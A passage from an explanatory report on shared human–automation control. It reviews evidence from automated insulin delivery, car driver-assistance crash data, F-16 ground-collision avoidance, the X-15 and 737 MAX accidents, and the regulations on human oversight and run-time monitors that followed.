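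The pooled trials also recorded eight cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by lack of insulin. Seven were in people using automated systems, and the analysis estimated their risk at 2.24 times that of the comparison groups, with an interval from 1.13 to 4.42. That interval looks too narrow for so few cases. If the groups were equal in size and had the same risk, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The difference deserves attention but could be due to chance.

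*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* attributes the ketoacidosis in its trials to failures of the tubing that carries insulin into the body or to people not using the device as instructed, rather than to the algorithms. That distinction helps an engineer decide what to fix, but tubing failures and misuse are still part of the risk for a wearer deciding whether to use the system.

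### Half a million days of use

Ware, Bergford and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, analysed data from 8,604 people aged 1 to 90 in 11 countries who used CamAPS FX, a commercial system whose algorithm adapts to its wearer. With glucose targets near the default of 105 mg/dL, they spent an average of 72% of the time in range and a median of 2.2% below 70 mg/dL. Children under seven did worse, with 65% in range and 3.6% below 70, while people over 65 did best.

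Wearers can also influence the controller by choosing their own glucose target. Those who set it below 90 spent an average of 81% of the time in range, but their median time below 70 was 4.5%, above the recommended limit of 4%. People who choose low targets may also manage their diabetes more closely, so others might not get the same results by lowering theirs.

In more than 500,000 days of use, Ware and colleagues recorded 11 severe lows, or about one for every 125 years of use. Seven of the 11 appeared to result from people taking too much insulin manually, which the Glycemic Safety Tube theorem doesn't cover. The mistaken 5-unit dose is therefore a realistic example. There were also 13 cases of ketoacidosis. The automatic mode wasn't running in six of them, and four involved tubing failures.

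The true rates may be higher. The severe events came from the maker's safety monitoring, which depends on someone reporting them. The study also included only people who had used the automatic mode for at least eight weeks, so it left out anyone who gave up after a bad first month. It had no comparison group, so the figures don't show how many severe lows the system prevented. But half a million days is far more than any trial provides, and enough to show where the remaining danger lies.

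### Systems that need no announcements

A *fully closed-loop* system doses for meals without the user announcing them, which removes most of the reasons for manual doses. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, still counts detecting unannounced meals among the hardest problems. The software detects a meal only when glucose starts to rise, and the insulin it then delivers takes more than an hour to reach full effect.

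Early results are nevertheless encouraging. In the camp trial described in *Fully closed-loop systems*, 16 adolescents used an open-source system for three days in each of three modes: counting carbohydrates, giving rough meal announcements and announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three. Time below 54 mg/dL was 1.05% with counting and 0.0% in the other two. The trial was too small to establish differences between the modes, and glucose is easier to control at a supervised camp than in ordinary life. Announcements also seemed to matter less than in the study by Lo Presti and colleagues, possibly because the camp averages cover whole days, including nights, while that study measured the four hours after breakfast.

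People with type 2 diabetes usually still produce some insulin, which makes full automation easier. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis, who spent 52.8% of the time in the target glucose range with a fully closed loop and 37.7% with their usual treatment. They spent very little time below 70 mg/dL with either. One severe low occurred during the closed-loop period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time.

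A larger trial, COYOTE, is designed to follow 244 adults with type 2 diabetes for 26 weeks, half of them using a fully closed loop, according to its protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*. That should be enough to measure average glucose well, but 122 people using the loop for half a year adds up to only 61 person-years. At the rate Ware and colleagues found, about 0.5 severe lows would be expected in that time.

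## Crash and accident-avoidance records from cars and aircraft

Serious crashes are rare for any one driver, but so many people drive that police and insurers record large numbers of them. Most insulin trials, by contrast, see too few episodes of severe low blood sugar to measure how often they happen. The crash records cover two very different ways of sharing control. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is imminent. Partial driving automation steers and controls speed continuously while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. There is strong evidence that emergency braking prevents crashes, but no convincing evidence yet that partial automation does.

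### Braking at the last moment

The largest recent study is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Nine carmakers supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and analysts matched them with police crash reports from 16 states. The table shows how much less often vehicles with emergency braking crashed, with 95% intervals in brackets. The bottom row counts only crashes that injured someone, and compares vehicles whose emergency braking also detects pedestrians with all other vehicles, including those without emergency braking.

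| Type of crash | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious or fatal injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

Police reports don't include how far each car travels, so PARTS used a method called *quasi-induced exposure*. Analysts count how often cars run into the vehicle ahead and how often other vehicles hit them from behind. A car's own emergency braking shouldn't affect how often others hit it, so analysts use the second count to estimate how much time the car spends in traffic.

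Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and get hit from behind 1,000 times. Cars with it hit the vehicle ahead 250 times and get hit from behind 500 times. They evidently spend about half as much time in traffic, so without the system we would expect them to hit the vehicle ahead 500 times. They hit it 250 times, a 50% reduction.

The method would overstate the benefit if emergency braking made cars stop so abruptly that more drivers ran into them. If cars with the system were hit 550 times instead of 500, the estimated benefit would rise from 50% to 55%, even though the only change was 50 extra crashes. This bias is probably small, because a different method gives a similar answer. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used odometer readings to calculate crashes per mile for one model, the Nissan Rogue. On motorways, emergency braking roughly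 halved the rate of running into the vehicle ahead, with an interval for the reduction of 29% to 64%.

All the cars with emergency braking in the PARTS study also had a collision warning. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drivers who heard the alarm and braked in time.

### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The US Air Force's F-16s have a system that works on the same principle. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, fixated on a target, or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn.

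The software repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues' filter also simulates a backup manoeuvre.

An F-16 diving at 30° and 250 metres per second, with its wings level, would lose about 210 metres of height in a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It loses another 125 metres for every second before the pull-up starts. Starting five seconds early would add a safety margin, but the system would then act at about 835 metres, and pilots attacking ground targets dive below that height on purpose. A system that kept interrupting them would be useless in combat, and they would probably switch it off. Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that operates its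 fighters, therefore requires the system to activate only when it has to.

The first save came in 2014, during such an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive a split second before it would have hit the ground.

Defence Blog explains that the system needs no action from the pilot, who can still override it. Pilots therefore keep final authority as long as they are able to use it. If a pilot passes out, the system flies the recovery. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee the system saved this way.

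In an undated count, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. These numbers are much smaller than those in the car data, but each case is unusually convincing because a diving aircraft with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. That much stronger claim can't be supported without also counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

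Engineers wrote the system's rules, and it neither learns from data nor adapts in flight, so its record is only indirect evidence about learned assistants. Fisac and colleagues put a similar monitor around a learning controller, but only on a small drone. Singletary and colleagues' F-16 filter corrected a human pilot rather than a learning controller.

### Cars that steer while the driver watches

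Partial automation combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. It could prevent dangerous situations that would otherwise require emergency braking. In a field study of Cadillacs that Cicchino cites, hard braking was less common when the automation was on.

Cicchino tested whether partial automation leads to fewer crashes, using police reports from 17 states. On motorways, where drivers mostly use these systems, Nissan Rogues with partial automation ran into the vehicle ahead 26% less often than Rogues with emergency braking alone. Cicchino repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers rarely use the automation. If the automation had caused the difference, it should have mostly disappeared on these roads, but it grew to 43%.

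Lane-departure crashes followed a similar pattern. Rogues with partial automation had 25% fewer of these on motorways and 31% fewer on slow roads than Rogues with only a system that corrects the steering as the car drifts out of its lane. The difference was larger in the dark, so better headlights may explain part of it. In BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference.

The slow-road test doesn't prove that the automation has no effect. Cicchino knew how far each group of cars travelled, but not on which roads. People who drive a lot on motorways have more reason to buy the system. They would have more motorway crashes per total mile and fewer on slow roads, which would hide a real benefit on motorways and create a false benefit on slow roads. Buyers may also be more careful drivers. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and Cicchino concludes that there is "no convincing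 evidence" of a safety benefit.

The PARTS results are consistent with this. Cars that only warn drivers about leaving their lane did not have significantly fewer crashes where a single car left the road. Cars that also correct the steering had 5.3% fewer, and those that steer continuously as well had 4.4% fewer, so continuous steering added no measurable benefit overall. Only the cars with continuous steering had significantly fewer serious and fatal crashes. The reduction was 12%, but this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.9% to 21.2%.

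The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) compares partial automation to convenience features such as power windows and heated seats. The comparison seems fair for the systems studied so far, although these were early versions.

### Where the drivers were looking

Crash investigations can sometimes establish what drivers were doing, which crash rates can't show. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit a stationary car at more than 115 km/h. Neither the driver nor the Ford braked in either crash, and three people died in total.

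BlueCruise tracks the driver's gaze with a camera and gives an alert when the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. Each glance at the road restarted the timer, so the system classified the driver as attentive. The car was covering about 13 metres every 0.4 seconds, and a driver who glances at the road that briefly has little chance of noticing that a car ahead isn't moving.

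In the Philadelphia crash, the driver-monitoring camera recorded the driver looking straight ahead. An image from two seconds before impact shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone else hold a phone in the same position and look at it, the system classified that person as watching the road.

The other safeguards failed at the same time. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control is designed not to respond to stationary vehicles, because its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and cause needless braking. For the same reason, the emergency braking system brakes only when its detection confidence is very high. In Philadelphia, it detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but its confidence was too low to trigger braking. The F-16's system has an easier task because its map already contains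 the ground.

Even late braking would have helped. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) that starts braking hard 45 metres from a stationary vehicle hits it at about 39 mph (63 km/h). That reduction in speed lowers the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to below 1%.

These crashes show how reliance on automation can kill, but not how often it does. The Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol was probably about twice the legal limit, which Ford emphasised in its response, as Shepardson notes for Reuters. A drunk driver with a phone might have crashed without BlueCruise too. The NTSB cites studies of ordinary driving in which people looked away for longer, and did more things unrelated to driving, when partial automation was on. These studies are better evidence that the problem is common, though some drivers may have chosen quiet moments to look away or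 do other things, which would reduce the danger.

### Figures from the makers

Carmakers know when their systems are switched on, information that outside researchers usually lack. This could make carmakers' figures the best available, but the comparisons they publish can be badly misleading.

Tesla's executives have described its partial automation, Full Self-Driving, as ten times safer than a human driver, and Elon Musk has shown a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In a letter to NHTSA that relies partly on a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) lists several problems with these claims:

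- Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. The national category includes many milder crashes.
- The national figures cover all cars on the road, which are on average much older than Teslas and have fewer safety features.
- Tesla attributes a crash to the automation only if it was on within the last five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the automation steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's method doesn't count the crash against the automation.
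- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it.

The type of road can matter even more. According to Cicchino, interstate motorways carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A system that prevented no crashes but that people used only on interstates would therefore seem 62% safer than average driving. Cicchino cites a study that adjusted Tesla's figures for Autopilot, an older system, to account for motorway driving. The adjusted gap between driving with and without Autopilot was smaller than Tesla had reported.

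Official crash counts are a poor measure of how safe partial-automation systems are. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the partial-automation crashes in NHTSA's database, mostly because its cars report crashes automatically. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash from an online forum, nearly two weeks after it happened. A maker that detects its crashes reliably therefore looks worse than one that misses them. The database also leaves out miles driven, so it can't be used on its own to calculate crash rates.

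For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers reviewed 736 reported crashes of self-driving cars to make a fair comparison with human drivers, and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them to the police. Using mileage that Waymo voluntarily supplied, they then found that its driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This is good evidence for the safety of those cars, but it can't be applied to partial automation, where safety also depends on a person paying attention.

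### Buyers, switches and software versions

Field data are best at measuring average effects on common crashes. They can also cover events that no experiment could, such as the 5,744 serious or fatal rear-end crashes in the PARTS analysis. But even with 98 million vehicles, PARTS couldn't get a stable estimate for fatal crashes alone. Collecting more data also doesn't correct for differences between the people who have a system and those who don't.

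Makers often sell features in bundles, which makes it hard to identify the one that helped. An insurance study found that emergency braking reduced damage claims for BMWs by 13%, and by 25% in cars that also had adaptive cruise control. The extra reduction may have had nothing to do with cruise control. Cicchino later found that the BMWs with cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked over a much wider range of speeds.

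Researchers usually know whether a car has a system but not whether the driver uses it. In a study of Volvos that Cicchino describes, people had partial automation on for between 0.2% and 65% of their motorway miles. If a system prevents 30% of certain crashes while it is on, and owners use it for 20% of the miles on which those crashes happen, the total number of those crashes falls by only 6%. Cicchino's data included 69 motorway crashes in which a Nissan Rogue with partial automation left its lane. Chance could easily change such a number by more than 20% in either direction, so a 6% benefit or harm would be undetectable.

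The software may also change during a study. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether Full Self-Driving responds properly when drivers' visibility is poor, and it has since linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. Tesla meanwhile updated the software, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. A crash rate that combines miles driven before and after such an update does not accurately describe either version.

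Emergency braking has also changed, but more slowly. Its estimated benefit rose from 45.5% in cars from 2015–2017 to 51.6% in cars from 2021–2023, so an average over all years is still useful. An assistant that adapts to each driver may have no single version to measure.

Another difficulty is that there will soon be hardly any new cars without emergency braking to use as a comparison. IIHS reports that by December 2026 carmakers had completed a voluntary commitment to fit it to new passenger vehicles. Because of this shortage, PARTS already has to apply a special correction to models from 2020 onwards.

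### Lapses and deliberate risks

Drivers rarely hit the car ahead on purpose, so halving these crashes is strong evidence that an assistant can reduce unintended errors in ordinary use. The evidence is indirect because police reports don't reliably distinguish drivers who looked away from those who chose to follow too closely. IIHS found that these reports usually omit phone use.

The benefit was somewhat smaller for serious and fatal crashes. PARTS suggests that these more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle. That fits the idea that emergency braking is better at correcting lapses than at rescuing drivers who take large risks. The F-16 saves are clearer evidence about lapses, since a pilot who has passed out isn't choosing to take a risk.

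These successes come from systems with a narrow job. The error they correct leads to a specific kind of crash, the correction is simple, and the person does all the driving until the last moment, so they have less opportunity to stop paying attention. A learned assistant could meet the same conditions, but not if it steers continuously.

Drivers might still respond to emergency braking by taking more risks elsewhere, and a study of rear-end crashes would miss this. Insurance claims are a better check because they cover many kinds of crash. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of claims for 2015–2023 Mazdas. Cars with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Any extra crashes from riskier driving don't seem to have cancelled the benefit.

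## Accidents and the certification rules that followed

Anyone who approves a shared-control system relies on assumptions about what the human operator will do, and an accident investigation can show which of those assumptions were wrong. The X-15 rocket plane that crashed in 1967 had a controller that adapted in flight. The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 neither learned nor adapted, but its approval depended on a written prediction of how pilots would respond to a fault.

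### How the X-15's controller adapted

The X-15 flew from ordinary air to the edge of space and back within minutes. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect at the top of the flight and a very strong effect at the bottom. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller on the third X-15 adjusted for this. The controller raised its gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, a sign that the aircraft was on the verge of instability, and then held the gain there. In thin air the gain rose to its maximum. As the air thickened, the trembling would start at a lower gain, and the controller was supposed to reduce the gain to match.

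The designers therefore didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely. The system was reliable over 65 flights, and for flights out of the atmosphere NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s.

But the controller could measure the trembling incorrectly. Electrical noise, turbulence and sharp commands from the pilot could all drive the gain too low. Slack in the mechanical linkage or very large commands could hide the trembling and leave the gain too high. Even a modest command could then require the tail surfaces to move faster than their hydraulic actuators allowed. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so if pitch corrections used all their available speed, the pilot lost control of roll. This happened briefly on two flights before the fatal one.

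The adaptation also hid information from the pilot. It compensated for failed electronic components so well that pilots generally didn't notice the failures. It removed the changes in stick force from which a pilot can normally tell that the aircraft is slowing down.

### Five minutes in November 1967

In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct Major Michael Adams's last flight second by second. One minute after he launched from a B-52, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing his aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had tested the experiment under flight conditions, because managers required such tests only for equipment they considered critical to the flight.

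Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments, and later said he had lost automatic damping in pitch and roll. The small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air worked only intermittently. As he rocked the wings in a planned manoeuvre, the aircraft banked too far and its nose began to drift right.

According to NASA's *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle* (2023), Adams's X-15 was 15° off its heading at the top of the flight, 81 kilometres up. The control room had no display of heading, yet the flight controller told Adams that his heading was "going in the right direction".

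Adams then switched to a separate stick that controlled the rockets directly. His main attitude display had two modes, and he had selected the one that pilots used only occasionally, for precise experiments. Barshi and colleagues find that his responses made sense for the other mode. He didn't correct the drift, and he forgot the required step of disengaging the adaptive controller. Within half a minute the aircraft was flying sideways, and at an altitude of about 70 kilometres it went into a spin while travelling at five times the speed of sound.

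The aircraft came out of the spin at 36 kilometres, upside down and diving steeply. NASA judges that Adams had a good chance of recovering. But seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to swing the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26° per second. The aircraft was falling so fast that the air became roughly twelve times denser in about 20 seconds. The controller's gain needed to drop quickly, but the oscillation prevented the controller from reducing it. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died.

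The accident board concluded that Adams missed the heading error because he was distracted, misread the display and possibly had vertigo. But "disoriented pilot" is probably too simple a description. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments, and concluded that he had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also emphasises how the electrical, control and instrument failures shaped his decisions.

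The design relied on Adams to remember which mode his display was in and to switch off a malfunctioning controller, both under an extremely high workload. Switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. Barshi and colleagues also think the flight was very likely recoverable if the control room had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only accident up to then that killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few piloted vehicles have had such controllers, so this record is weak evidence of how safe they are. Engineers kept working on adaptive control after the accident. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System,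 a large rocket, draws on the X-15's design.

### Two controllers that are safe apart

The X-15's final oscillation came from the controller, the actuators and the aircraft. Engineers call an oscillation a *pilot-induced oscillation* when the pilot is part of the loop that keeps it going. Each correction takes effect late and goes too far, so the pilot makes a larger one in the opposite direction. The pilot may fly other aircraft well, and the aircraft may settle if the pilot lets go of the controls.

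During an X-15 flight in August 1961, the aircraft was swinging from side to side, and the pilot suspected that his hand on the stick was adding to the motion. According to the *X-15 Pilot Questionnaire* (1961), he let go and the next two or three swings were smaller, but they grew when he took hold again.

Slow actuators make these oscillations more likely. Suppose a pilot commands the tail to swing 10° each way once a second, which requires a peak speed of about 63° per second. A tail limited to 26° per second swings only 6.5° each way and reverses about 0.14 seconds late. Adding the pilot's reaction time of 0.3 seconds brings the total delay to 0.44 seconds, longer than the 0.35 seconds at which the crossover model of a pilot became unstable. With smaller commands the tail keeps up and the extra delay disappears, so a test with gentle manoeuvres may not reveal the problem.

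Testing the pilot and the machine separately can't show that they are stable together. New names such as "aircraft-pilot coupling" avoid implying that the pilot is at fault.

### The pilot that Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. MCAS moved the stabiliser if the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and one sensor measured an angle above a threshold. Because this rule was fixed, the accidents are not evidence about learned software, but learned assistants can depend on the same kind of assumption about people.

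The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out what Boeing assumed would happen if MCAS activated by mistake:

- Pilots would easily recognise the fault and could counter it with the ordinary controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, for example by using the trim switches to move the stabiliser back.
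- They would follow the emergency steps they had memorised in training.

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the guidance allowed Boeing to assume a response within three seconds. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The classification determined how much protection the design needed.

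Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The pilots therefore had to deal with a moving stabiliser but not the alarms that the failure would also have set off.

Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would undo each of them, according to an international review quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). But the errors add up if the crew only partly undoes each activation. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 10 steps each time and the pilot moves it back only 8, the stabiliser is 10 steps out of position after five rounds, the same as after one activation that the crew never countered.

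### What the crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor wrongly read about 20° higher than the right. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns that the wings are about to lose lift. The left and right instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push but did not fully undo the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

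The pilots' corrections were also part of the loop. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the MAX that each time pilots released the trim switch after a correction, MCAS reset and, if the sensor still read too high, moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. An alert was supposed to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

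A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the repeated movement and switched off the electric trim. The captain then switched it back on, the problem returned, and he switched it off again. They flew the rest of the way using the manual trim wheel.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots in an emergency directive how to recognise the fault and to leave the electric trim off. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar failure, with sensor readings 59° apart. They appear from the flight data to have switched off the trim, but the stabiliser was already out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. Shortly before the crash, the electric trim seems to have been on again. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

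None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. This is strong evidence that the assumption was wrong, although the pilots' actions also mattered. Indonesia's final report criticised the design and certification of MCAS but also blamed the airline's pilots, its maintenance, and the supplier of a faulty part, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

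The NTSB made seven recommendations. It said that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond correctly to a failure, the FAA should require them to consider every alert the failure could set off. It also recommended that the FAA develop validated ways of testing such assumptions, write these methods into its rules, and require cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and the industry had already warned that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

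The international review team also questioned whether training can prepare pilots for failures they have never encountered, even in training (JATR, 2019).

The repaired MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. A new monitor also shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands. The FAA wanted to ensure that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. In proof terms, this widens the set of permitted human actions to include slow ones. The crew still has to fly the aircraft, and Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures.

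### What authorities accept in place of proof

The main current rules rely on a mixture of design requirements, tests, monitoring and limits on change. None of them requires a mathematical proof that covers the person in the control loop.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for aviation distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* the same year. F3269, a standard from the standards body ASTM International, covers run-time monitors on aircraft. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance, and the US medical regulator, the FDA, has guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices. The EU's AI Act applies across many industries.

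| Document | What it assumes of the person | How the maker shows that this is reasonable | Learning after approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA roadmap | People remain accountable for what the system does | No settled method yet | A separate problem, still to be solved |
| EASA guidance | Users understand the system well enough for their share of the task | A defined division of tasks, usable explanations and human-factors evaluation | Outside its scope |
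| ASTM F3269 | No quick reaction, if the backup is automatic | Conventional assurance of the monitor and the backup | Possible in principle, in the part that the monitor supervises |
| UN Regulation 171 | The driver watches the road and can intervene at once | Driver monitoring, audits, track and road tests, and reports from use | No special permission; relevant software changes need approval |
| FDA guidance | Users operate the device as its instructions describe | Evidence for the device, plus agreed tests for each planned change | Yes, within a plan approved beforehand |
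| EU AI Act | A competent overseer can understand, override and stop the system | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Yes, within changes assessed beforehand |

EASA distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1) from human–AI teaming (Level 2). In the simpler form of teaming, the system carries out assigned tasks and the person keeps full authority. In the more advanced form, the person and the system share an understanding of the situation and can adjust who does what, so the person gives up some authority. The maker then has to show that the person can still follow what the system is doing. The FAA is at an earlier stage. Its roadmap sets out principles for developing assurance methods but does not set approval requirements.

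### A simple controller that can take over

F3269 offers the closest substitute for proof. It has the maker add a monitor to any complex function the maker can't fully verify. If the aircraft approaches a set limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler function that can be verified by conventional means. The regulator can then concentrate on the monitor, the switch and the backup. GlucOS, which controls insulin delivery, and the F-16's ground-avoidance system use the same idea.

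In the X-15 accident, the aircraft had a way to stop the bad controller, but a person had to remember to use it. A monitor could in principle have detected that the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed and automatically switched to a lower, fixed gain. It would not have corrected the heading error or stopped the electrical fault, and a sudden change of gain during a violent dive would also have needed testing.

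A monitor also has to detect when something is wrong. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, lists the lack of ground truth during operation as a limit of run-time monitoring. The repaired MAX avoids part of this problem. If its two sensors disagree, the software can leave MCAS off without determining which sensor is right, because the pilots can fly without it. Software that is steering a car round a bend can't switch off as safely.

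If the backup consists of handing control to a person, the maker again has to show that the person can take over in time.

### Drivers, patients and overseers

UN Regulation 171 applies in countries that have adopted it, including those of the EU, but not in the United States. It treats the driver as responsible throughout and requires the system to check that the driver is engaged. If the driver isn't, the system must give increasingly urgent warnings and eventually stop the car if the driver still doesn't respond. It must also lock out drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Carmakers may not exaggerate the system's abilities in advertising.

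This is more demanding than telling drivers to watch the road. But a camera can detect only where the driver seems to be looking, and that wasn't enough to prevent the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia. A rule based on engagement therefore needs evidence that drivers who satisfy the monitor can also react in time.

The FDA's approach deals most directly with change. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests the manufacturer will use for each, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can cover some changes that the software makes automatically or for an individual patient.

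For example, the maker of an insulin pump might get permission to retrain its meal predictor as long as the new version passes stated tests. Recorded data can't show how wearers will respond to the new version, so the plan would need to include studies of their behaviour as well as the predictor's accuracy. *Science of Safe AI* also points to a lack of statistical tools for retraining on new patient data while keeping evaluation rigorous.

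The AI Act imposes the broadest human-oversight duty. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

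These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Aircraft and cars are mostly exempt because separate laws govern their approval, but EU lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

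### Does oversight protect anyone?

One objection to these rules is that they move the risk to the overseer. A maker can describe a fault as manageable because a person will correct it, then blame that person for failing to do so. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The MAX fits this description fairly well. Boeing's assumption about pilots lowered the official severity of the hazard, which reduced the protection the design had to provide.

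Ben Green makes a similar argument about government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, Green concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that requiring it can make a faulty system seem acceptable.

People do sometimes rescue a failing system. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight switched off the electric trim and landed safely. If the design of MCAS had prevented this, everyone on board might have died. This is a good reason to let people intervene, but it doesn't justify relying on them to do so correctly within three seconds.

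Another reply is to test the overseer as carefully as the machine. Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before the agencies adopt it, and the NTSB asked for something similar in aviation. A realistic test would include the alarms, the misleading display, the other tasks that compete for the person's attention, and participants who have used the system long enough to trust it. Such tests can't cover every failure, but Boeing's tests left out alarms that its engineers could have predicted.

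The most convincing reply is to ask less of the person. *Science of Safe AI* recommends designing on the assumption that users will make mistakes and use systems in unintended ways. The repair of the MAX follows this principle, since pilots can still intervene but safety no longer depends on their doing so immediately. A regulator could apply this principle to a learned assistant by asking what happens if the overseer does nothing for ten seconds. A kitchen robot that stops by itself may only delay a meal, while a car at 30 m/s will travel 300 metres in that time.
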